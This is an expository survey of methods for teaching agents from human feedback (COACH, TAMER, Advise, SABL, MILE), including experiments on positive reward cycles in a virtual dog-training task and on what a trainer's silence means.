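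Σ_a ∇π(s, a) v(s) = v(s) × ∇(1) = 0

With v(s) = V(s), Q becomes the advantage. COACH uses the trainer's feedback *f* in its place:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Many reinforcement learners, called actor-critic methods, learn a separate "critic" to estimate the advantage. In COACH the trainer is the critic.

Suppose each of the three routes has one parameter θ, which starts at 0, and the dog chooses a route with probability proportional to exp(θ). The probabilities are then equal and V is 5. The dog takes the shortest route and receives +5. With α = 0.1, that route's parameter rises by 0.33 and the other two fall by 0.17, so its probability rises from 0.33 to 0.45 and V rises to about 5.9. If the dog took the shortest route again, it would receive +4.1. Taking the detour would now earn it −0.9, whereas before the update it would have earned 0, which leaves the policy unchanged.

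### What the convergence proof requires

COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, if the trainer's average feedback equals Q(s, a) − v(s) for the learner's current policy. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that the trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner to know that policy. In practice, the trainer estimates the policy by watching the learner act.

Because v(s) can be any number, the trainer does not need to know how well the dog usually does at this point. A trainer who overrates all three routes by the same amount still satisfies the condition. But the differences between routes must be right on average, and they depend on what the dog will do later along each one. The feedback must also be numerical. A trainer with only "right" and "wrong" buttons cannot distinguish +5 from +4.1, so the proof does not cover ordinary labels.

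Shah and colleagues also found that the COACH update gives later steps as much weight as the first, although the d(s) in the theorem gives them less. COACH therefore behaves as if future rewards were not discounted. In their example, one direction earns 10 at once, and the other earns 4 and then 10 a step later. The second is better only if 4 + 10γ exceeds 10, which requires γ above 0.6. Their version, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step *t* by γ^t. They prove that E-COACH converges under reward, policy and advantage feedback, whereas COACH can settle on a poor policy under reward or policy feedback.

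### Simulated trainers

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning in an 8 × 5 grid, where the agent had to go around a row of forbidden cells. A program gave one of three kinds of feedback, and they ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

- **Task feedback** was +5 at the goal, −1 in a forbidden cell and 0 elsewhere. Q-learning did best. TAMER could fail, and COACH did poorly until the researchers let feedback affect earlier actions as well as the latest one.
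- **Action feedback** also gave +1 for each move that matched the best policy. TAMER did slightly better than COACH, while Q-learning went round in circles to keep collecting praise.
- **Improvement feedback** was the advantage for the learner's current policy. COACH did best. Q-learning still did badly after 100 attempts in 14 percent of runs, and TAMER never improved in 29 percent.

The program computed the advantage exactly from the learner's policy, which no human trainer can do. The version of TAMER also matters, because the printed update adds each signal to a running total, whereas the usual TAMER moves its prediction towards the latest signal. With a running total, old praise for a detour remains until enough criticism cancels it. Advise also ranks actions by a running total of labels, so it could have the same difficulty, but the comparison included neither Advise nor SABL.

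Shah and colleagues, by contrast, found that Q-learning learned well from advantage feedback in their 10 × 10 grid, though TAMER again had difficulty. They argue that TAMER should in principle cope as long as its predictions keep up with the changing feedback, because the action with the highest advantage is always the best one to take.

### Training a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds it chose to move forward or backward, turn either way, or do nothing. The trainer gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 by pressing buttons on a game controller.

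A real-time version of COACH applies each signal to actions from 0.2 seconds earlier and, with less weight, to earlier actions. For the +1 and −1 buttons, the weight halves about every half second further back. For the +4 button, it takes nearly four minutes to halve, so one press can reinforce a whole routine.

The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes:

1. approaching a ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near
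2. backing away from a near ball and turning away from a distant one
3. following the ball
4. going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder
5. driving to the cylinder

For the last one, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed +4 when it got there. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

TAMER learned the first three behaviours but failed at the last two, which the trainer had built up from simpler ones. It tended to forget earlier lessons when it learned new ones, and it could not apply a single reward to a long series of actions.

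The study shows that COACH can work on a real robot with noisy camera images. It is much weaker evidence of how COACH compares with other methods, because the only trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, who deliberately used diminishing praise and scaled feedback, both of which suit COACH. The study did not test whether an untrained person would do as well.

### Praise that made TAMER stop

The researchers then constructed a case in which praise had the opposite effect from the one the trainer intended. The robot was to stay still whenever it saw the ball and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer used many rapid rewards, which added up to a large signal, to teach it to stay still for the ball, and then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it moved forward.

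TAMER predicts the size of the trainer's next signal, so a reward smaller than the prediction lowers the prediction. Suppose the predictions are 3 for staying and 2 for moving forward, and the trainer gives a reward of 1 for staying. With a step size of 0.6, the prediction for staying falls to 3 + 0.6 × (1 − 3) = 1.8, which is below the prediction for moving forward. In COACH, by contrast, any positive signal makes the rewarded action more likely.

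This is a problem for methods that predict the size of a signal, but not for the Bayesian ones. In Advise and SABL, a positive label always raises the odds that an action is correct, as long as the trainer is right more often than wrong.

### Adding the learner's behaviour to the likelihood

The Bayesian methods could also accommodate policy-dependent feedback, because Bayes' rule allows the probability of a label to depend on the learner's current behaviour as well as on the action and the target policy.

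A-SABL needs only a small change to model feedback as a comparison with the learner's current behaviour. If the average in its formula weights each action by how often the learner takes it, δ becomes the advantage.

Suppose the dog always walks through the green cells, then tries the detour and receives praise. The agent is unsure whether the trainer values the green cells, the detour and the shortest route at 0, 5 and 10, as before, or prefers the detour and values them at 0, 10 and 5. With κ = 1, ε = 0.2 and a trainer who always responds, the praise has a probability of about 0.80 under both hypotheses, so it shows that the detour is better than the green cells but not that it is best. Under Advise with C = 0.8, the same praise would be 4 to 1 evidence for the detour over the shortest route.

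If the dog adopts the detour and later receives praise for trying the shortest route, that praise has a probability of 0.80 under the first hypothesis and 0.20 under the second. This praise therefore favours the shortest route by 4 to 1, and the earlier praise does not count against that route.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a similar likelihood in a survey of the ways people can teach a robot. Praise means that the trainer prefers what the robot did to what the trainer expected, and punishment means the reverse:

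P(praise) = exp(β r_did) / [exp(β r_did) + exp(β r_expected)]

Here r_did and r_expected are the rewards of the two behaviours, and β measures how reliably the trainer's response follows the difference between them. With β = 0.28, a trainer praises the detour with probability 0.80 if they expected the green cells and 0.20 if they expected the shortest route.

This approach is difficult because the agent cannot observe what the trainer expected. The agent knows its own policy exactly, but the trainer has seen only some of its actions and may be slow to notice an improvement. The agent must therefore estimate the trainer's impression of its policy, whereas COACH relies on the trainer to judge the policy itself.

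In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) use the learner's behaviour in a method where people compare two clips of behaviour instead of praising or criticising one. Each clip is labelled with the policy that produced it. Without that label, an agent may attribute a bad outcome to chance when it came from a poor policy. The method improved learning in simulated robot tasks, and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the idea to language models.

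Cho and colleagues score behaviour by regret, which measures how far it falls short of the best policy. If we leave out a term that rewards randomness, the score is Q(s, a) for the policy that produced the clip, minus V(s) for the best policy. In the example with three routes, the detour scores 5 − 10 = −5 whatever the dog usually does at the start. The dog's policy affects the score only through what happens after the choice, so regret would not reproduce the change from praise to criticism in the dog experiment.

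## Do people reward to motivate or to inform?

An agent that tries to collect as much praise as possible will learn the right behaviour only if its trainer gives praise with such an agent in mind. A trainer who uses praise as an incentive has to consider every way the agent could earn it, whereas one who uses it to inform the agent only has to judge whether the latest action was right.

In simple tasks, both kinds of trainer give the same feedback. If a dog only has to press a lever, both would give it a treat for pressing. Their feedback can differ when the agent can return to an earlier state, because praise for individual steps may create a positive reward cycle, a loop of actions that brings the agent back to where it started with a net gain of reward. An agent that maximises reward may repeat the loop forever instead of finishing the task, whereas an agent that treats praise as a sign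 of correctness has no reason to.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) based a test on this difference in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*. People who expect a learner to maximise reward should avoid creating positive reward cycles, while people who use rewards to send messages need not, because the cycles do no harm in that case.

### The garden-path task

The test uses a three-by-three grid of tiles. A dog starts in the bottom left corner, and the trainer wants it to enter a house in the top right corner. A path runs up the left edge and along the top to the house. The four tiles at the bottom right are a garden, which the dog must stay out of. The correct route is therefore up, up, right, right.

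After each move, the trainer sets a slider that runs from a mild shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (+0.5) to treats (+1). Suppose a trainer praises every correct move, including leaving the garden, and scolds every incorrect one. The dog could then walk in a loop:

| Move | Feedback | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Up the path | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Up the path | +0.5 | 1.0 |
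| Right along the path | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Down into the garden | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Down, still in the garden | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left, back to the start | +0.5 | 1.0 |

If the trainer gives treats at the house, the correct route earns 2.5. A dog that goes round the loop once before entering the house earns 3.5, and it can earn more by never going in. The trainer could prevent this by saving the reward for the house, punishing the garden moves more heavily, or making the rewards potential-based.

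### Judging single moves

In the first experiment, 39 online workers each judged 24 moves by 24 different dogs. These covered every possible move on the grid, so the researchers could add up the feedback each worker would have given for the six moves in the loop. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 workers, with a mean of +1.20.

Ho and colleagues then grouped the workers by their overall patterns of feedback. One group of 17 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as a trainer sending messages would. Another 17 did what the researchers call "state training": they rewarded any move onto a path tile and punished any move onto a garden tile, whichever way the dog was heading. The other five workers had mixed patterns, and only one of them gave feedback that would suit a reward-maximiser.

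State training fits neither account. It is a poor incentive, because the dog can earn praise at every step by walking back and forth along the path. It is also a poor message about which action is correct, because it includes praise for walking away from the house. When asked beforehand what the dog should learn, 12 of the 17 state trainers mentioned the house, so most seem to have understood the task. Ho and colleagues suggest that the trainers may have been teaching an intermediate lesson, such as "stay on the path", before the full route.

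State training also causes problems for Advise and SABL, which model a trainer's errors as independent. On the middle tile of the left edge, a state trainer praises both "up", which is correct, and "down", which is not. If the agent has tried both equally often, Advise assigns them the same probability of being correct. If it has tried "down" more often, Advise assigns "down" the higher probability.

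Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the same data with a different clustering method in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. They found the same two main patterns, in groups of 15 and 16 workers, with eight workers in neither group.

They also tested whether people use treats and shocks as incentives but praise and scolding as messages. Of 80 new workers, half had a scale with only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub and biscuit) and half had only verbal feedback. The researchers counted a positive reward cycle only if the worker's own answers about what dogs prefer implied that a dog would find it worthwhile. At least one such cycle was created by 36 of the 40 workers with the physical scale and 35 of the 40 with the verbal scale.

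### Training one dog over time

Workers who judge a single move by each dog cannot adjust their feedback as a dog learns, so in the second experiment of the 2015 study, 37 workers each trained one dog over eight game days. The researchers scripted the dog to improve regardless of feedback, to perform perfectly on days 6 and 7, and to walk the six-step loop on day 8. Total feedback for the loop was positive for 24 of the 37 workers, with a mean of +0.67. This was lower than in the first experiment, and the workers had also gradually reduced their rewards for correct steps.

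In 2019, Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 41 workers and a dog that performed perfectly for seven days in a row. The mean total for the loop was +0.19, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.17 to +0.55, so it was no longer clearly above zero. The workers still rewarded correct steps along the path, by about +0.43 each.

These falling rewards weaken the case against incentives. A trainer using incentives might also reward early progress and withdraw the rewards once the dog has learned the route. Ho and colleagues reply that such a trainer could easily have made the loop unprofitable by cutting rewards faster, and that other loops may still have been profitable. But the scripted dog did not walk the loop until the end, so the workers had little reason to think their rewards needed correcting. Falling rewards also fit the advantage model, in which praise fades as the learner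 improves.

### Teaching learners that exploit praise

In the third set of experiments in the 2019 paper, people trained learners that actually responded to feedback. Each of the three experiments in this set had 180 participants, divided equally among six types of learner. Four types maximised reward. Two of these were model-based, meaning they knew how moves worked on the grid and could plan ahead, and two were model-free, meaning they learned the value of each move by trial and error. The other two types used Bayes' rule to infer the target policy from the feedback, much as SABL does.

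Participants taught their learner for ten game days of up to ten steps each. They used five buttons in place of the slider. The researchers counted a day as successful if it took fewer than seven steps.

Participants generally taught both kinds of learner to stay on the path, but had much more trouble getting the reward-maximisers to enter the house. The table compares the Bayesian learners with the reward-maximisers. In the middle columns, a positive number means that the Bayesian learners were more likely to succeed, or that their advantage grew from day to day. The last column compares the rewards participants gave for the first three steps of the correct route.

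| Learner | Success (log-odds coefficient) | Change in success per day | Difference in rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog that moved at random 20% of the time | +0.35 | +0.07 | −0.002 (p = 0.86) |
| Dog that made no random moves | +1.71 | +1.03 | +0.012 (p = 0.36) |
| Child that moved at random 20% of the time | +0.40 | +0.11 | None detected |

All the differences in success were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The sizes of the coefficients depend on how the researchers coded the comparison, so they do not translate directly into success rates.

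The participants did not give smaller rewards to the learners that exploited them. In the first experiment, they gave slightly larger rewards to model-based learners than to model-free ones, although model-based learners plan ahead and so can exploit a loop more easily. In all three experiments, they had less success with the model-based learners.

A reward-maximiser could learn the task from incentives, but people did not adopt a strategy that suited such a learner. Ho and colleagues simulated 1,000 trainers for each type of learner, using a fixed strategy that gave a large reward for entering the house from the path and moderate punishments for entering the garden or walking backwards. Every type of learner, including the Bayesian ones, learned the task from this strategy. The experiments did not test whether people could use the strategy if someone explained it to them.

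### Feedback as information about value

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) offers a theory of why people would use feedback to inform. In this theory, trainers usually use praise to tell the learner that an action is valuable because of what it leads to, rather than as a reward to pursue in itself. Opening a jar of honey, for example, is valuable because it leads to the honey.

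Suppose a trainer gives a pigeon food for stepping towards a button. If the food is only a reward, stepping away from the button also becomes valuable, because it lets the pigeon step towards the button again. The trainer then has to punish steps away, and a longer task needs many more corrections. If the food is instead information about value, the pigeon can conclude that the button is worth reaching.

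Information about one action can also reveal the trainer's view of a whole plan. In another example, a mother scolds a toddler for climbing onto a chair from which he could reach a knife on the kitchen counter. The toddler can infer that climbing onto the counter and playing with the knife are also wrong. Goal-directed SABL similarly uses feedback on a single move to infer the trainer's goal.

The two interpretations also lead to different predictions about what happens when feedback stops. A girl who shares her toys only to earn her father's praise should stop sharing when he is away. If she has taken his praise as information that sharing is worthwhile, his absence gives her no reason to stop. She may also come to enjoy sharing for its own sake (a "reward update" in the theory).

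Ho and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. Three months after the rewards stopped, these children were still eating more of it than children who had received no reward. This result does not fit a learner who eats the vegetable only for the reward, but it is indirect evidence for the theory, because the rewarded children may have tasted the vegetable more often and grown used to it.

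The researchers call the evidence for the mental abilities in their theory "circumstantial". Much of it comes from studies of how children imitate others rather than how they learn from praise and punishment.

### How people interpret punishment

The experiments with virtual dogs show how people give feedback. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, examined how people expect others to understand it. In four experiments, they found that:

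- people expected a harmless punishment that sent a message to work as well as a harmful one
- in some situations, they preferred the harmless punishment
- they readily looked for the message behind a punishment
- they expected someone to learn more from a punishment when its message was easier to infer

A simple incentive account does not easily explain the first result, because a harmless punishment gives the person little to avoid. But these findings are mainly about what people expect punishment to do, and do not show that harmless punishments change behaviour as much as harmful ones.

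Mott and Solomon (2025) separated the punishment someone received from the punishment they believed they had received. Some punishments were directed at the person and others at the action. When recipients mistook one type for the other, people predicted the recipients' future behaviour according to the type the recipients thought they had received. This again supports the idea that people see punishment as a message, but it too is evidence about predictions.

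Even praise can have the opposite of its usual meaning. The 2019 paper describes earlier experiments in which people took praise as a good sign and criticism as a bad one if they thought the teacher did not know their ability, and the reverse if they thought the teacher did. A learner that only adds up rewards cannot make this distinction, and neither can Advise or SABL, because their models do not include what the trainer believes about the learner's ability.

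What people learn from a punishment also depends on what they already believe about the punisher. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) used a model of how people explain each other's actions to show that observers can rationally draw opposite conclusions from the same punishment. One person may conclude that the act was wrong, and another that the authority is not legitimate.

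Szanton, Martin and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that victims are more satisfied with a punishment when the offender understands the reason for it, but also that people sometimes punish without communicating anything. *Punishment* (2019) adds that players in economic games do not typically respond to punishment by cooperating more. It suggests that their response depends on the motives they attribute to the punisher, such as wanting to teach them or simply to get ahead.

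### Other explanations for the loops

People might create positive reward cycles because they think the dog is short-sighted. An agent that considers only the next reward chooses the action that brings the most praise right away, so it behaves the same whether it treats praise as an incentive or as a message.

Suppose the dog is on the last path tile before the house and will get +1 for going in. It could instead go down into the garden, left onto the path, up, and right to where it started. With the feedback from the table, the dog gets −0.5, +0.5, +0.5 and +0.5 on this shorter loop. Repeating the loop forever is worth about 2.1 with a discount factor of 0.9, but only about 0.35 with a discount factor of 0.7. Looping forever is worth more than entering the house only if the discount factor is above about 0.83.

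Ho and colleagues asked the 39 workers in the first experiment whether the dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback, and 35 said it would. This question was about how the dog would value a sequence of feedback, not whether it could plan one. A worker could answer yes and still doubt that a dog beside the house would enter the garden, accept a scolding and plan a route back to more praise.

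The third set of experiments is stronger evidence against this explanation, because participants taught learners that actually exploited loops and still did not reduce the rewards they gave. However, the participants may not have understood what they were seeing. A trainer who thinks a looping dog is confused might keep praising the correct steps to help it.

If people are rewarding a short-sighted learner, the results are still evidence against agents that add up human praise over long periods, but not against TAMER, which considers only the trainer's next signal.

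Trainers may also assume that the learner has preferences. If they believe that the dog loses 0.2 in effort with each step, it loses 1.2 over the six steps, which cancels the average gain of +1.20 from the first experiment. The dog might also want to go into the house. Ho and colleagues recognise that learners can have such preferences but assume in their analysis that these are negligible.

All these experiments also used essentially the same nine-tile map, which the researchers had designed so that reasonable messages would create a loop. They therefore do not show how often positive reward cycles occur in ordinary teaching. Knox and Stone's maze experiments suggest that the problem is not unique to this map, but their maze was also a small grid. Ho and colleagues leave open whether parents create positive reward cycles that real children exploit.

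People may also use the same reward to motivate and to inform. Ho and colleagues point out that if rewards were arbitrary signals, a trainer could just as easily use a shock to mean "correct" and a treat to mean "incorrect". Treats probably make good messages partly because they are pleasant. A real dog that knows what its trainer wants may still need a treat to do it. An agent running SABL doesn't need this motivation, because its designer programmed it to follow the policy it infers.

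## What does a trainer's silence mean?

Advise ignores silence, while SABL interprets it according to the trainer's strategy. Two groups of researchers got seemingly conflicting results about what people's silence means. In the studies by Loftin and colleagues, trainers who often stayed silent usually did so after wrong actions, so silence suggested disapproval. Cederborg and colleagues found that their agent learned best when it treated silence as approval.

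### When trainers stay silent

Loftin and colleagues measured trainers' strategies in the task where a dog learns to chase rats. For each training session, they calculated the share of correct actions that received no label, which estimates μ+, and the share of incorrect actions that received none, which estimates μ−. They called a session balanced if both estimates were below one half and inactive if both were above it. A session was reward-focused if only the estimate of μ+ was below one half, and punishment-focused if only the estimate of μ− was.

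They did this for the volunteers who tested SABL and I-SABL and for paid online workers who taught the same task. Some of the workers saw a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of the dog.

| Trainers and agent | Balanced | Reward-focused | Punishment-focused | Inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, dog | 93 (41%) | 125 (55%) | 6 (3%) | 3 (1%) |
| Paid workers, dog | 151 (85%) | 25 (14%) | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) |
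| Paid workers, robot | 188 (88%) | 21 (10%) | 0 | 4 (2%) |
| Paid workers, snake | 64 (84%) | 7 (9%) | 2 (3%) | 3 (4%) |
| Paid workers, arrow | 43 (83%) | 6 (12%) | 1 (2%) | 2 (4%) |

The numbers are counts of training sessions. Loftin and colleagues (2014) call the volunteers' 227 sessions "participants", but only about 100 volunteers finished training a dog, and many of them trained several.

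Volunteers were reward-focused in more than half of their sessions, compared with about one in nine for paid workers. Many of the volunteers came from a Japanese dog forum and a Facebook group about training with rewards, so they were not typical trainers. The paid workers had a reason to label as much as possible because they earned a bonus if the agent got at least 90 percent of situations right. The researchers also excluded workers' sessions in which the agent got fewer than half of the situations right. This removed people who were making no effort, but it may also have removed some who gave few labels for other reasons.

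Punishment-focused training was rare in every group. An agent in this task that knows nothing else about its trainer should therefore treat silence as mild disapproval or ignore it.

The cut-off at one half misses some informative silences. Suppose a trainer criticises every action that seems wrong but praises only 60 percent of those that seem right. The trainer is silent less than half the time in both cases, so the session counts as balanced. But the silences come only after actions that seem right, so each one is as strong a sign of approval as a positive label. Loftin and colleagues make the same point in defence of I-SABL, which estimates μ+ and μ− instead of sorting trainers into categories.

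### What influences the choice of strategy

Trainers' strategies were most clearly related to their experience with dogs. In the first volunteer study, people with more experience of training dogs were significantly more likely to be reward-focused. In the second, where only four people had no such experience, 62 of 83 sessions began with a reward-focused strategy, compared with 64 of 144 in the first. Experience itself may not be the cause, because many dog trainers have learned that treats have fewer side effects than punishment, and the Facebook group existed to promote reward-based training.

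People's strategies did not differ significantly when the agent looked like a dog rather than a robot (p > 0.21), or like a snake rather than an arrow (p = 0.10). Loftin and colleagues had expected people to be more reluctant to punish a dog than a machine.

In other sessions with paid workers, the dog cried out when punished. Reward-focused training made up 24 percent of sessions with the cry at both bonus levels, compared with 14 and 10 percent without it. Loftin and colleagues suggest that the cry made people feel sorry for the dog. They found no significant difference in strategies between the conditions, but only 25 and 46 sessions included the cry, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Showing workers the percentage of situations the dog had learned also had no significant effect.

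### How often trainers make mistakes

SABL's model also requires a value for the trainer's error rate, ε. Loftin and colleagues estimated it at 0.085 for the volunteers and 0.034 for paid workers who taught the dog or the robot. Some volunteers said they had pressed the wrong button or responded too late. Both estimates are well below the 0.2 set for the learners in some of the simulations, but the task was easy to judge because trainers could see where the rat was coming from.

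These estimates come only from explicit labels, because silence does not show whether the trainer misjudged the action. This makes it hard to compare trainers with different strategies. Suppose a reward-focused trainer, with μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9, misjudges 5 percent of actions. When the dog is right a quarter of the time, about 11 percent of this trainer's labels are wrong, because the trainer ignores most wrong actions but usually praises the few it mistakes for right ones. That share falls to about 2 percent once the dog is right three quarters of the time. The volunteers' higher figure therefore does not prove that they judged actions less accurately than the paid workers.

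### How strategies change during training

To see whether trainers kept to one strategy, the researchers classified the two halves of each volunteer session separately. The strategy stayed the same in 84.7 percent of sessions in the first study and about 92 percent in the second. The most common change was from reward-focused to balanced, which happened in 10 of the first study's 144 sessions. Those 10 were 15.6 percent of the sessions that began as reward-focused. Loftin and colleagues suggest that these trainers wanted to protect what the dog had learned by punishing its remaining mistakes.

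Trainers' descriptions suggest that the meaning of silence changes more often than these figures indicate. One volunteer rewarded every correct action at first and ignored mistakes, then rewarded correct actions only at random once the dog had improved. If μ+ rose from 0.1 to 0.4 while μ− stayed at 0.9, both halves of the session would still count as reward-focused. But with ε = 0.2, the silence ratio would rise from 0.35 to about 0.63, so each silence would be weaker evidence of a mistake. Another volunteer ignored early mistakes because the dog was new to the task, but punished later ones.

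If praise fades as the learner improves, as MacGlashan and colleagues propose, silence will increasingly follow correct actions. Consistent with this, *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that people training a TAMER agent gave more feedback early in training and far less later. But their feedback may have dropped because they had fewer mistakes to criticise or had lost interest.

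I-SABL gives all the trainer's responses equal weight when it estimates the trainer's strategy, so its estimate may be slow to adjust if the strategy changes. Loftin and colleagues say their model could be extended to let the strategy change over time.

### Human trainers for Pac-Man

Cederborg and colleagues were the first to test Advise with human trainers. Their 26 volunteers watched five-minute videos of Pac-Man, which paused after each move so that the volunteers could press "c" for a correct action or "b" for a bad one. The researchers made the videos by playing the game themselves, sometimes winning and sometimes dying. Everyone judged the same moves, so differences in the results could not come from some trainers having seen better play than others.

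The volunteers first played the game and judged a practice video. They then judged one video on each of two boards, without being told what silence would mean. Next, 13 of them learned that Pac-Man would take silence to mean he had not made a mistake, and the other 13 learned that he would take it to mean he could have done better. Both groups judged the same two videos again, mirrored so that the volunteers would not recognise them.

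A Q-learning agent then played 1,000 games on each board, using one trainer's labels to guide its choices. The agent assumed that each label was correct with probability C = 0.7. It used the version of Advise that allows several correct actions in a state.

For comparison, the researchers built a simulated trainer, or oracle, from a policy that always won. It approved of moves the policy would have made and criticised the rest, except that it stayed silent about moves it had not come across while learning the policy. The table shows the agent's average score over the 1,000 games.

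| Source of labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No trainer | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

The researchers had expected people to be worse trainers than the oracle, but people who were given no instructions about silence were better on both boards. On board 2, their labels raised the score 36 points above what the learner achieved without a trainer, twice the oracle's gain. On board 3, the increase was 59 points, about three times the oracle's gain.

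The oracle did worse because its labels allowed for only one way to win. When Cederborg and colleagues looked at these labels, they found that the oracle had criticised moves that led to a win by another route. A person, by contrast, could approve of several good strategies. The oracle was still useful in dangerous situations, where only one move would escape the ghost.

This result supports using people's labels with Advise, but it does not show that people judge moves better than any program could, because an oracle that approved of every winning move might have beaten them. The oracle and the people may also have labelled different numbers of moves. The published margins of error treat each of the 30 learning runs per trainer as a separate observation, so they understate how much the results could change with a different group of 26 people.

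### Silence as approval

The human trainers stayed silent after about 30 percent of moves. The researchers used the labels given without instructions to compare three ways of treating silence: ignoring it, counting it as approval and counting it as disapproval. Counting it as approval gave the best results on both boards.

More surprisingly, it also worked better than counting silence as disapproval when the trainers had been told that silence meant disapproval. The same interpretation therefore worked better under both sets of instructions, which suggests that an agent doesn't need to adjust its interpretation of silence to the instructions. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* nevertheless cites this study as showing that the agent must make that adjustment.

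One explanation is that people naturally use silence to mean "fine", and keep doing so even when told otherwise. If any instruction only disrupted this habit, that would also explain why telling people that silence meant approval lowered the scores. But telling them the opposite should have disrupted the habit more, and the scores barely fell.

The instructions also gave the two groups different rules for pressing the buttons. People told that silence meant approval were to press "b" whenever Pac-Man could have done better, and "c" only if they were sure he had taken the best action. They may therefore have criticised moves that were good enough to win, as the oracle did. The other group could press "c" for any reasonably good move and kept "b" for serious mistakes. These differences in labelling, rather than silence, may explain most of the difference in scores.

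Cederborg and colleagues also point out that the filmed moves were better than random ones, which is a problem for their result on silence. With C = 0.7, counting a silence as approval raises the probability that a move is good from 0.5 to 0.7, while a move not in the videos stays at 0.5. The agent therefore becomes more likely to copy the player in the video, which helps if the player is good, whatever the trainer meant by the silence.

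They tested this by giving the agent a "good" label for every filmed move, and then a "bad" label for every one. The "good" labels worked significantly better, although they contained no information from any trainer. At least part of the benefit of treating silence as approval could therefore come from the quality of the filmed play.

This also means that the results do not necessarily conflict with those of Loftin and colleagues. Suppose 80 percent of the filmed moves are good, so the odds that a given move is good start at 4 to 1. Silence from the reward-focused trainer in the junction example multiplies these odds by 0.35, leaving them at 1.4 to 1. The move is still more likely to be good than bad, with a probability of 58 percent. If a dog instead picks one of four directions at random, its odds of being right start at 1 to 3, and the same silence lowers the probability from 25 percent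 to about 10 percent.

The two groups also measured different things. Loftin and colleagues counted how often silence followed right and wrong actions, which is direct evidence of what silence means. Cederborg and colleagues measured how well an agent learned under each interpretation of silence, which also depends on the moves in the videos and how the agent uses the labels. The counts are stronger evidence of what trainers mean, but they come from a task where every action was clearly right or wrong. In Pac-Man, people may have stayed silent because they could not tell whether a move was good.

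### An experiment to settle the question

Cederborg and colleagues suggest repeating their study in tasks where treating silence as approval is not always an advantage. A researcher could mark every acceptable move in each state, then prepare videos in which 25, 50 or 75 percent of the moves are good. Trainers would judge the videos without any instructions about silence, and the researcher would compare how often each trainer stayed silent after good and bad moves.

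In all three sets of videos, trainers who use silence to approve should be silent more often after good moves, and reward-focused trainers should be silent more often after bad ones. If the pattern changes from one set to another, silence depends on how well the agent is doing, as it would if trainers compared each move with the agent's usual behaviour.

The researcher could also test whether silence helps an agent learn. Two agents would start with the same estimate of how good the filmed moves are, but only one would use the silences, so any difference between them would come from the silences. A third comparison, with trainers teaching an agent that responds to them, would show whether people use silence differently when watching a recording.

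Cederborg and colleagues suggest that one trainer's silence could mean the action was acceptable, another's could mean it was bad but not disastrous, and in a third case silence might give the agent no information. For future work, they propose an agent that works out what silence means for each trainer, which is close to what I-SABL already does.

### Trainers who are not watching

Silence can also mean that nobody saw the action. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018) extended policy shaping to robots that work for long periods with only occasional supervision. Their robot favours actions that will gain it information when someone is paying attention, and actions that have already received positive feedback when nobody is.

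SABL could take attention into account by treating silence as a mixture of two cases. Suppose the reward-focused trainer from the junction is watching only half the time, and the agent cannot tell when. A trainer who is not watching is always silent, so the silence ratio becomes

(0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.72

compared with 0.35 for a trainer who is always watching. Labels keep their full weight, because only a trainer who is watching would press a button.

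*DQN-TAMER* (2018) treats missing feedback as random, much as Advise does. At each step, the trainer's response reaches the agent with a fixed probability. The simulated trainer can also leave for good before the agent has finished learning, after which silence carries no information about the agent's actions. This made earlier algorithms learn less well but affected the new one less.

### Silence from people who supervise robots

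Some systems avoid the question by detecting only disapproval. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) reviews agents that learn from brain signals. Most of these agents look for the response that occurs when a person notices an error. If they don't detect it, they assume that the feedback was positive or that there was none. They have still learned, but it is an open question whether a direct signal of approval would help them learn better.

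A similar assumption is common when a person supervises a robot and takes control if it is about to make a mistake. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, argue that if the person does not step in, the robot's behaviour was good enough. They model the decision to step in as

P(step in) = Φ(Q(s, a) − Q̄ − c)

where *a* is what the person would do, Q̄ is the average value of what they expect the robot to do, and *c* is the effort of taking over. The function Φ rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when its input is 0.

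Suppose a person would send the robot dog left at the junction, which is worth 8, but expects it to go right, which is worth 5. If *c* is 1, they step in with probability 0.98, so silence would be strong evidence that they expected something better than going right. If *c* is 4, the probability is only 0.16, and silence may just mean that stepping in was not worth the effort. The person also has to decide before seeing what the robot does, so their silence reflects what they expected, which may differ from what happens.

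In four simulated tasks, MILE matched or beat the other methods with the same number of interventions. But the simulated trainer was a program that followed MILE's own model of when a trainer steps in. Like the simulated tests of I-SABL, these tests therefore show what the method can gain if its model is right.

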